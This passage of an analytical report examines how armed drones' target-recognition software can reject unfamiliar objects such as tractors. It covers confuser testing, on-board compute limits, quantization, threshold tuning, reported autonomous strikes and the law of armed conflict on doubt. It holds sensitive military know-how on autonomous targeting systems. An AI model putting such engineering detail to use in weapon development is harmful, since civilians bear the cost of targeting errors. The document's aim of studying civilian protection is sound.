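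*OSAD* (2024), a paper on detecting aircraft in radar images, notes that ordinary detectors often miss unknown aircraft types or label them as known ones. Montoya and colleagues found the same two errors with everyday photographs, so the problem isn't limited to radar.

### Testing with confusers

Military testers have an older way of checking whether software rejects objects that aren't targets. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR, explains the terms used by a test centre of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. An operator assigns the software one or more target types to look for. A confuser is an object that resembles a target and is included to see whether the software mistakes it for one. The confuser rejection rate is the percentage of confusers that the software rejects. In a programme to identify people carrying large weapons, the confusers included lumber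 and farm tools.

Testers choose confusers for their resemblance to the target, unlike classes held out at random. They also look for "bad actors", the confusers that cause an unusually large share of the errors for a particular target. Suppose software rejects 190 of 200 confusers, and the ten it accepts are the only ten combine harvesters. Its rejection rate is 95%, even though it mistakes every combine harvester for a target.

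Testers also have to decide what counts as an error. One example in the chapter is whether detecting the civilian version of a military truck should count as a correct detection or a false alarm. According to the chapter, testers can avoid such questions with a "don't care" class, which has no effect on the score. In tests for an armed drone, putting civilian trucks in that class would hide one of the most serious errors the drone could make.

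In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (2004), Ramamoorthy and Casasent tested rejection with background patches and four confusers, two from earlier work and two new. The four confusers are a small sample of the possible lookalikes.

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) ran a more recent version of such a test on radar images in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. They divided the vehicles into ten target classes, three classes of "in-library" confusers and a group of "out-of-library" confusers. They trained the networks to reject the in-library confusers and used the out-of-library ones only in the test. In the terms used earlier, the two groups are known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

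The researchers trained the networks with the Objectosphere loss, which makes feature norms large for targets and small for confusers, and used the norm as the familiarity score. Most of the training images were computer-simulated. The table shows the results of adding 250 real images, or about 19 per training class, and of combining 25 networks.

| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on targets, without rejection | Accuracy on targets and confusers, with rejection |
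|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 82.3% | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| One | 250 | 91.2% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 79.7% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 95.2% | 92.2% | 74.0% |

Combining networks helped when the training data included real images, but made every result worse when it didn't, because the networks had all learned from the same imperfect simulations. The best AUROC was 95.2%, but the corresponding accuracy was only 74% when the software had to reject confusers as well as name targets. Flynn and colleagues report that many of the remaining errors were confusers accepted as one of two particular target classes. A search could identify the confusers responsible.

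Developers who lack photographs of foreign vehicles and plan to use simulated ones may have the same problem. A few real images per class made a large difference here, but simulated colour photographs may differ from real ones in ways that simulated radar images don't.

### Aircraft, ships and drone images

Some military tests use optical aerial images. In *Open set recognition of aircraft in aerial imagery using synthetic template*, Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) adapted two open-set methods that compare an image with stored templates. They trained these methods on computer-generated images of military aircraft.

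In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) applied yes-or-no classifiers to satellite images, where the task was to separate ships from clutter. Both a single binary classifier and the category-aware version identified unfamiliar images better than OpenMax. This gives the idea some support outside DSIAC, although ships in satellite images are very different from tractors seen from 100 metres.

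Two recent papers test open-vocabulary detectors on images closer to those a drone would take. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) uses overhead images, and *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) uses drone images. Both measure whether a model can find objects it is given by name, which is a different task from rejecting lookalikes.

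### A colour camera at low altitude

Of these results, the visible-light ones from Safaei and colleagues are the closest to what a drone's colour camera would need. The number of pixels is realistic, since a vehicle at 1,000 metres in the DSIAC infrared images is about as long as the 80-pixel vehicle in the earlier drone example, but the viewing angle is different. A long lens a kilometre away shows a vehicle's side, with its wheels or tracks, while a camera on a drone overhead shows mostly its roof, bonnet and load. A truck and a tractor might be easier or harder to tell apart from above, and the DSIAC results don't show which.

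The narrow range of unfamiliar objects is a more serious gap. In the DSIAC tests, they were mostly other military vehicles, with at most two civilian types. None was a tractor, bus, cow, wreck or heap of debris. The database also includes people, but the tests did not use them. The openness formula gives about 12% to 21% for the four DSIAC tests, compared with about 76% for the farm example with a hundred unfamiliar classes.

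Some of the missing objects, such as cows, would probably be easier for a classifier to reject than another armoured vehicle, but civilian trucks built on a military chassis could be harder. The DSIAC averages therefore don't set a lower or an upper limit on a drone's performance among civilians.

The images are also easier to work with than a drone's. Both DSIAC papers use images of vehicles already located and cropped, so they don't cover missed objects, badly placed boxes or boxes drawn around background. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists vibration, platform motion and dead insects on the sensor window among the conditions that tests tend to leave out.

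The chapter estimates that verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre in realistic tests over open country would mean identifying every relevant object in an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which it calls infeasible. Even if the software made no false alarms, testers would need to cover about 3,000 square kilometres to support that rate with 95% confidence. Placing tractors, buses and wrecks on a test range is much cheaper, but the result then depends on which objects the testers thought to include.

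## Declining on board a small drone

A small drone has to run its familiarity check on the same computer as its detector, with little power and sometimes without a radio link. Simple familiarity scores add almost no computation. Using a second model to check the detector's output, such as SAM 3, which had some of the lowest error rates on everyday photographs, is much harder to do on board.

### What rejection adds to the detector's work

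Researchers often test drone software on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made by Nvidia. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on recognising traffic signs, lists the board's memory as 8 GB and its power range as 7 to 25 watts. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a detector for drone images took 41.2 milliseconds per image on this board and drew 11.4 watts. The paper gives 20 images per second as the usual minimum for a drone flying below 30 km/h. That rate allows 50 milliseconds per image, which leaves about 9 milliseconds after detection for a check on every image.

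The time left varies with the detector and the hardware. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) measured roughly 25 to 80 milliseconds for YOLO and RT-DETR models on the Orin Nano, and 10 to 20 milliseconds for most of them on the larger AGX Orin.

The table compares the main kinds of check. The memory figures assume 2,048 features per object, four bytes per feature and 100,000 stored training examples. The figure for SAM 3 instead assumes two bytes for each of the model's 850 million parameters.

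| Check | Extra computation | Extra memory | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability or highest logit | A few operations on the logits | Almost none | 0.15 to 0.25 ms on a Tesla T4 |
| Mahalanobis | A distance to each class average | About 17 MB | 3.7 ms on a Tesla T4 |
| k-nearest neighbours | A comparison with stored examples | About 820 MB | Varies with the number of examples |
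| Ensemble of ten networks | Nine more passes | Nine more networks | About 90% of total time, energy and memory |
| SAM 3 | One pass of a second, larger model | About 1.7 GB | About 100 ms on an A100 |

The T4 timings come from *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) and cover only computing the score, not running the network that produces the features. The T4 is a data-centre processor, so the same scores would probably take longer on an Orin Nano. The Mahalanobis score could then use up the 9 milliseconds, especially if the software scored several boxes one at a time.

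Timings also depend on the implementation. ASH took about 1 millisecond in the same test, but Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can make inference many times slower. They also note that very few papers on these scores consider time or memory.

Computing one distance score for the whole image takes less work than computing one per box. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested such scores on YOLOv10 to detect degraded images. They are better suited to that than to finding a single unfamiliar object, such as a tractor. An 80-by-40-pixel vehicle covers less than 1% of a 640-by-640 image, so it may barely change the score.

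An ensemble of five networks would slow the 41.2-millisecond detector to about 206 milliseconds per image, or fewer than five images per second. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) says this delay is often prohibitive for real-time uses and instead produces several sets of detections in a single pass. The 90% figure in the table comes from *UfM* (2026), which estimates distance from images rather than detecting objects. One of its methods runs a different member of the ensemble on each video frame, which saves computation but still requires the computer to hold every member in memory.

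SAM 3's parameters would fit in the Orin Nano's memory, so speed is probably the greater obstacle. If SAM 3 ran 20 times slower than on the A100, it would take two seconds, during which a drone at 30 km/h travels about 17 metres. Software that speeds up ordinary detectors may not help much. *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision* (2026) found that the gains from TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for faster inference, did not carry over to Grounding DINO. Models that answer in text are also slow, because they generate the answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), one such model generated about 25 tokens per second on an Orin Nano Super. At that rate, a ten-token answer would take 0.4 seconds after the model had processed the image.

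The drone needs to run a computationally demanding check only before it acts on a target label, not on every image. A 206-millisecond check is practical at that point if the drone can wait for the result. If the check takes too long, crashes or runs out of memory, the drone should decline to act on the label, because a missing result is no evidence that the object is familiar.

### Compression to low precision

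Developers often make a network smaller and faster through quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits, such as 16, 8 or 4 instead of the usual 32. The rounding can move a familiarity score across its threshold without changing the label.

In the earlier Mahalanobis example, the tractor differed from the average truck only in the second feature (4 against 2), which has a variance of 0.25, so its distance was 16. If rounding changes the tractor's second feature from 4 to 3.5, the distance falls to 1.5²/0.25, or 9, and the tractor is accepted at the threshold of −10. The same error in the first feature, which has a variance of 4, would change the distance by 0.06.

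In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) simulated 16 quantization methods on ten vision-language models such as CLIP. They found that rounding does the most harm to the directions in which features vary least. The Mahalanobis score gives those directions the most weight, so it may be particularly sensitive to compression. The researchers did not test that score, but they measured others, including the maximum softmax probability and energy.

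Calibration improved in nearly 40% of the tests with 8-bit numbers. Some models also became better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and this ability closely followed classification accuracy. But when the researchers compressed both the image and text networks without further training, calibration error rose by 98% on average. A drone with a fixed query list could avoid part of this problem, because developers can compute the text embeddings at full precision before the flight.

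Compression also made the models depend more on background. Bouguerra and colleagues compared accuracy on animals in ordinary surroundings with accuracy on animals in misleading ones. With simple quantization, the relative gap grew by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points when the weights had 4 bits. A method that rotates the features before rounding them caused no significant increase at 8 bits. A drone's classifier that depends more on background could give more weight to the road beneath a tractor.

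Standard tests can miss such changes. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression lowered the accuracy of one family of vision transformers by less than one percentage point on ordinary test images but by substantially more on images in a different style. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025), 16-bit versions of four YOLO models gave almost the same results as the originals on blurred and noisy images, but some 8-bit versions differed from the originals by more than five percentage points under light noise.

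A small detector may not need 8-bit numbers. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) tested a fruit detector on an Orin Nano Super. Reducing the precision from 32 to 16 bits cut inference time from about 12 to 6.2 milliseconds, and going down to 8 bits brought almost no further gain. Developers with a similar detector could stop at 16 bits and avoid most of the risk. Those who compress further would have to set the rejection threshold again and repeat the tests with unfamiliar objects on the compressed network.

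### Over-rejection in new conditions

A new season, terrain or camera can make familiar objects look unfamiliar. Suppose truck scores in summer follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 6.7 then keeps 95% of trucks. The table shows what happens if snow lowers the scores but the threshold stays at 6.7.

| Conditions | Average truck score | Trucks rejected |
|---|---|---|
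| Summer | 10 | 5% |
| Light snow | 8 | 26% |
| Heavy snow | 6 | 64% |

Almansour and Tonguz measured this effect on real overhead images. They trained a ResNet-18 on one collection of aerial scenes and tested it on another with the same classes, so every image belonged to a known class. Ideally, a score for detecting new classes would not differ between the two collections, giving an AUROC of 50%. The six scores had AUROCs from 71% to 77%, so the new images tended to score as less familiar. The classifier still labelled 84% of those images correctly, down from 98%.

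*OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that combines new classes with new conditions. It has 157,674 images in five collections, including satellite, drone and infrared images. The team trained networks on 94 classes of satellite images, then tested whether the networks could separate those classes from others in all five collections. Average performance fell by about 20–30% when images of the same type came from different heights, angles or times, and by about 30–40% when the type of sensor changed. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the methods often mistake known classes for new ones. Most of the classes are scenes, such as churches and farmland, so the figures may differ for vehicles.

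In these tests, the simplest scores, the maximum softmax probability and the highest logit, did well among the post-hoc scores in nearly every collection. This is useful for a small drone because they also need the least computation.

Scores may be sensitive to new conditions partly because of how researchers choose them. *COOkeD* (2025) points out that far test sets usually differ from the training images in conditions as well as in class. A score can do well on such a set by responding to changes in lighting or image quality, but it will then also reject a snow-covered truck.

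Some of these rejections are correct, though. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates new-class detection, which should accept every known object whatever the conditions, from failure detection, which should accept only those the classifier names correctly. When Zhang and colleagues added altered images of known classes to the ImageNet test, classification accuracy fell from 76% to 54%. An armed drone would be right to reject the misnamed images, so over-rejection is a problem mainly when the classifier is still right.

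Developers can reduce the problem by training on more varied images. Training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, raised one familiarity score's AUROC on this harder test from 61.2% to 69.7% for near objects. The drone could also test for a general change of conditions by comparing a group of recent images with the training images. Almansour and Tonguz tried this with groups of 16, 32 or 64 images, and some statistical tests detected the change reliably even with 16. If every recent image looks unusual, the cause is more likely to be snow or a new camera than a single tractor. The drone should then suspend engagements until someone has checked the threshold on images from the new conditions.

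### Pressure to loosen the threshold

An operator whose drone declines a quarter of real trucks has a reason to lower the threshold. In the snow example, lowering it to 4.7 would again keep 95% of trucks in light snow. Suppose tractors in summer have an average score of 6, with the same spread as trucks. The original threshold accepts 36% of these tractors. If the operator keeps the lower threshold after the snow melts, the drone accepts 74% of them.

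Operators learn much more from everyday experience about the consequences of declining too often than about those of declining too rarely. When a drone declines a real truck, the failure is obvious because the target is still standing and the flight was wasted. But if the drone mistakes a tractor for a truck and strikes it, the operator may not see the result clearly and may go on believing it was a truck.

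The designers of Uber's test car, rather than its operator, added a one-second braking delay because of a similar concern about false alarms. The case shows that this concern can lead people to weaken a safety system, but not how often drone operators would do so.

Designers can also limit how often the software abstains. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for microcontrollers, which have far less memory than an Orin Nano. The method needs only one pass of the network per image and stores a short history of features and confidences. The software raises its estimate of uncertainty when these values change from image to image, when the label changes, or when confidence is low. It abstains when this estimate is among the highest it has recorded, as long as abstentions stay within the preset limit.

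The method suits a sensor that must keep giving answers, but its limit on refusals would be dangerous on an armed drone. If the software may refuse to classify 10% of objects, and 40 of the next 100 are unfamiliar, it can reject at most about ten of those 40 and will accept the other 30 or more. A threshold that adapts to recent objects has the same weakness, because after a run of unfamiliar objects it treats low confidence as normal. A limit on refusals makes sense only if a refusal does more harm than a wrong answer.

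Developers can reduce unnecessary declines more safely by collecting new images of familiar objects under the new conditions and setting the threshold from those. They should also measure how many unfamiliar objects the new threshold accepts. If the operator can change the threshold during a mission, nobody can know whether the published test results still apply.

### What can follow a decline

After a decline, the drone can ask a human, look again, return or end the mission without an attack. Each response has different requirements.

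| Response | Radio link | Endurance | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a human | Must work in both directions | Enough to wait for an answer | The person may see only the same unclear image |
| Look again | None | Enough for another pass | The network may repeat its mistake |
| Return | None, if the drone can navigate alone | Enough for the journey back | The drone can't fly as far from its base |
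| End the mission harmlessly | None, if the drone can choose a safe place alone | Enough to reach that place | An armed drone on the ground may remain dangerous |

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) recommends passing rejected images to a human. A drone can do this with still pictures instead of continuous video. A 50-kilobyte picture takes about four seconds to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link, and the person then needs time to study it. If no answer arrives, the drone should treat that as a refusal.

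Returning takes about as much energy as the outward flight if the wind doesn't change. A drone with 20 minutes of endurance therefore has to turn back after 10 minutes at most, and sooner if it needs a reserve. A one-way drone can use all 20 minutes to reach a more distant target, but it then can't return.

Without a communications link, a one-way drone that declines a target can only look again, search elsewhere or end its mission. Searching elsewhere exposes more objects to possible misclassification. If the software accepts 14% of unfamiliar objects and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly rejects ten in a row is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. If the drone can keep searching without limit, declining a target may only postpone a wrongful strike. The designer would need to limit the search and prevent the acceptance threshold from falling as the battery runs down.

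Ending the mission must also be safe for people on the ground. The drone must come down away from people, and its warhead must not explode on impact or when someone later approaches it. If the drone uses its camera to find an empty field, it may fail to detect a person there for the same reasons that it misidentifies a tractor. Choosing the place before launch avoids relying on the camera but requires accurate navigation. A one-way drone that cannot end its mission safely has no reliable option to decline, even if its software flags every unfamiliar object.

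### Doubt as a reason to decline

Declining is simpler than recognising everything. The software can decline whenever it lacks enough evidence for a target, without identifying the object as a combine harvester or a burnt-out bus. Any sign of doubt can be enough, such as low confidence, a poor familiarity score, a changing label or a blurred image.

Developers can also require an object to pass several independent checks. Like requiring passes in several frames, this rejects more unfamiliar objects but also misses some targets. Developers can choose to accept those misses, but no comparable choice would let a classifier correctly name every kind of vehicle it might encounter.

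The weakness of this approach is that the drone declines only when some measure indicates doubt. The tractor classified with 97.6% confidence may keep the same label from image to image and lie close to trucks in the feature space. In that case, two checks that use those features are likely to both accept it. Human review doesn't help either if the software sends only doubtful objects, because the reviewer never sees the tractor.

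The remaining errors will tend to involve the objects most like targets, such as civilian trucks and farm machines. Declining is still worth building in, since a basic check needs little computation and can prevent many other errors. But there is least reason to rely on it over farmland or in a town, where lookalikes are common and a mistake is most likely to kill a civilian.

### Area limits and human confirmation

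A check is more useful if it doesn't depend on the classifier. An area limit, for example, allows the drone to engage only inside a boundary that people set in advance. It doesn't make the classifier more accurate, but it can reduce the number of unfamiliar objects the classifier has to reject.

In the earlier example with 5 targets and 50 unfamiliar objects, a better familiarity check raised the share of accepted objects that were targets from 18% to 41%. If an area limit also excluded 45 of the unfamiliar objects and none of the targets, that share would rise to 87%.

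The limit works only if the information behind it is correct and recent. A tractor travelling at 30 km/h can cover 15 kilometres in half an hour, so civilians may enter an area that had none at launch. A time limit on the mission reduces this risk. The drone also has to track its own position, with a margin for error at the boundary. If it can no longer determine its position, it should decline, because it may be outside the permitted area.

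Before launch, a person can confirm a particular tank as the target, using information the drone's camera lacks, such as earlier observations or reports from the ground. The drone then has to find that tank again instead of judging every vehicle it passes. Approving only the class "tank" provides much less protection, because the network still decides which objects are tanks.

Confirmation also becomes less reliable over time, because the tank may leave and a tractor may stop in the same place. If the drone can't establish that the object it has found is the confirmed one, it needs a new confirmation or has to decline. A person who sees only the drone's image and the label "truck, 97.6%" is a less independent check than one who identifies the vehicle from other evidence before seeing the label.

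## Military practice and legal rules on holding fire

Armed forces have begun to use drones that pick their own targets from a list of object classes. Public accounts barely describe how the software handles objects that aren't on the list. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to hold fire in some cases of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold that a developer could use.

### Drones that choose among trained classes

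Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Israel's Harpy has been in service since the 1990s and can attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Tractors don't emit radar signals, so the Harpy's sensor can distinguish its targets from farm traffic much more easily than a camera can.

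A human operator still chooses the target for most camera-guided drones in the war in Ukraine. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after the operator has made that choice.

Reported exceptions date back to 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of that year. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, a Russian strike drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025, as selecting targets independently.

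### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line. Ukrainian officials and experts told The New York Times that operators had directed the drone to the station but let its software choose the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, and investigators found no antennas for contacting an operator. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a missing antenna alone would not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could be following a programmed route. The software is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said that the drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from a family of small computers that researchers use to test drone software, and that its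 data were not encrypted. Investigators could therefore read the stored terrain images and the code listing the classes of object that developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack.

These details all come from the Ukrainian side through one newspaper investigation. The modules its reporters photographed came from two other drones, which had failed to explode. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, described the strike as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting. Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this would hold only if the findings were confirmed.

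The deaths don't show whether the drone's software classified its intended target correctly, because the drone never reached that target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also reports that it failed to get round a building.

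A familiarity score would not have helped either. If the investigators read the code correctly, propane tanks were a known class that the developers had trained the drone to find. Open-set recognition can keep a drone from mistaking a tractor for a truck, but it cannot protect a normally civilian object that people have put on the target list.

The accounts give no error rates for the software. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that its developers had trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects. If so, it may have the same weakness as the radar classifiers that Flynn and colleagues trained on simulated images.

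### The Swedish demonstration

In January 2026, a small drone on a snow-covered Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar reports that the flight was part of a BAE Systems Bofors programme for low-cost loitering munitions, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People set the mission's limits and started it. A pilot stood by, continuously connected to the drone, but did not intervene.

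Ranking has a weakness similar to that of softmax. Unless the software also requires a minimum score, it will pick the top-ranked object even if none of the objects is a lawful target. TechRadar doesn't report whether there was a minimum, how the software calculated value or whether the range contained any civilian vehicles. One successful strike is also weak evidence of reliability, since a drone that succeeds only 5% of the time could still pass a single test.

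Neither TechRadar's account of this flight nor the accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike by Meduza and Tom's Hardware describe an "unknown" output, a familiarity score or a rule for declining. The drones could still have these functions, since developers may keep such details secret. But without a description or test results, outsiders have no basis for relying on them.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

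Software that does not use a neural network can also misclassify a friendly object as hostile. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's rule-based software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters.

The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its official inquiry in 2004. The Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, they were broad enough for the Tornado to meet them. The board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. In open-set recognition terms, the "missile" class covered too large a region.

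The Tornado also did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The software treated the lack of response as one sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not respond either.

Soldiers decided whether to fire, but this did not prevent the error. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have endangered them if the object had been a missile. A drone that holds fire on a truck usually doesn't put its operators at the same immediate risk, so its designers can more easily require it to wait.

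### The law on doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and the UK are parties to it, but the United States is not.

| Article | Situation | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | There is doubt whether a person is a civilian | Consider the person a civilian |
| 52(3) | There is doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action | Presume that it is not |
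| 57(2)(b) | It becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Cancel or suspend the attack |

Article 52(3) only partly fits classifier errors. It deals with doubt about how people are using an object, for example when soldiers may be occupying a farmhouse. If software can't distinguish a tractor from a military truck, the doubt is about what the object is. Article 57(2)(a) covers that second kind of doubt more directly, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. A reliable familiarity check could be part of that verification.

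The duty to cancel an attack applies when a mistake becomes apparent. If a classifier labels a tractor "truck" with 97.6% confidence, the software may show no sign of a mistake. A person might notice the tractor through another camera, but could not call off a drone that has no radio link. The drones examined after the Zaporizhzhia attacks apparently had no antenna that could receive such an order. Any check after launch on such a drone has to run on board.

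States also differ on how much doubt is enough. When the UK ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the article doesn't override commanders' duty to protect their troops. In July 2023, the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

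### US Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 edition, which replaced one from 2012, requires these weapons to complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing, so a drone without a radio link must end the engagement.

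This requirement covers unfamiliar objects only indirectly. If a drone's software classifies a tractor as a truck, and the drone is within its permitted area and time limit, nothing would trigger the duty to stop before it strikes. The directive addresses such errors mainly by requiring developers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements and to test the weapon under realistic conditions.

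The directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify which unfamiliar objects a test must include. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive this review for urgent military need. How well the policy protects a farmer therefore depends largely on what the testers and reviewers choose to ask for.

### The Geneva text

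States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a text by consensus. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that the talks ran late into the night amid opposition from states such as the United States and Russia.

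The definition matters most for drones that choose among object classes. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target". Shortly before the group adopted the final version, its chair explained that the revised definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. It covers a system if people give it a class of targets and the system itself determines which objects of that class to engage. Attacks on a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular military formation, are treated differently.

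Under that reading, the definition covers a drone sent to find and strike "trucks" in an area, so it separates approving a class of targets from approving a particular target.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a July 2026 draft required testing in realistic and variable environments. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. A developer would have trouble showing that these functions met that standard without testing them on unfamiliar objects.

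States changed the July draft before they adopted it. In a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said the group had deleted important paragraphs and a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair said the final text requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. His summary doesn't mention reliable identification, so the July wording may differ from what states agreed.

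The ICRC had also asked for a limit, included in earlier drafts, that would restrict these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. A classifier could correctly label it "bus" throughout, but the label would not show when the bus stopped being a lawful target. The class is a much better guide to legal status for tanks. A classifier could still label a tractor "tank" under this limit, but there would be far fewer cases in which a correct label is not enough to tell whether a target is lawful.

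The treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

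ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed negotiations on firmer rules. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. For now, developers have to work from existing law on doubt and national policies such as the US directive.

### Whether a number can express legal doubt

A drone's software needs a numerical threshold, but courts and legal guidance describe in words how certain an attacker must be. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, from the available information, that the target was a combatant. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities calls for the level of certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, rather than the strict standard of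 a criminal trial.

Some authors think developers could translate this standard into software. The military law specialists Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful. They accept that software would need to measure doubt accurately and account for the situation, but they see this as a technical challenge that developers might overcome. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot doesn't need to protect its own life, so its designers can have it hold fire when identification is uncertain. The UK's exception for protecting troops would have less force for such a robot, which supports holding it to a stricter threshold than a soldier under fire could follow.

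Others doubt that any calculation can replace legal judgement. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argues that the law contains no definition of a civilian precise enough to program. Additional Protocol I defines civilians mainly by what they are not, and applying the definition takes common sense and an understanding of the situation. The philosopher Peter Asaro, also writing in 2012, argues that decisions to kill require a human to interpret the law in each case.

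Sharkey's objection is strongest for people, whose status can depend on what they are doing. A tank is easier to define by its appearance. But even for vehicles, a classifier's confidence answers a narrower question than the law does:

P(lawful target) = P(label is correct) × P(lawful target | label is correct)

This formula assumes that a wrongly labelled object is never a lawful target. Suppose the labels "tank" and "truck" are each 95% likely to be correct. If 99% of the tanks in the area are lawful targets, an object labelled "tank" has about a 94% chance of being one. If only 70% of the trucks are lawful targets, because the rest belong to farmers and traders, an object labelled "truck" has about a 67% chance. The same threshold on the label would accept both. The second factor, the share of vehicles that are lawful targets, depends on who is using them, which a camera image may not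 show.

Even the first factor is hard to estimate, because it varies with the mix of vehicles in the area and software can be badly overconfident, as the US Air Force's experimental targeting program was.

These problems make a number unsuitable as a definition of legal doubt, but it can still serve as a minimum requirement. A commander could require the drone to hold fire when the score is below a set limit or when other evidence raises doubt, such as people near the vehicle. A high score alone would never be enough to authorise a strike. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument supports setting such a limit, and Sharkey explains why a person still has to judge whether the attack is lawful.

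A fixed number also lets reviewers check how many tractors, buses and wrecks the drone accepted as targets at that setting, and who decided that the rate was low enough. A general instruction to avoid attacks in case of doubt can't be tested this way until someone specifies what the software should treat as doubt.
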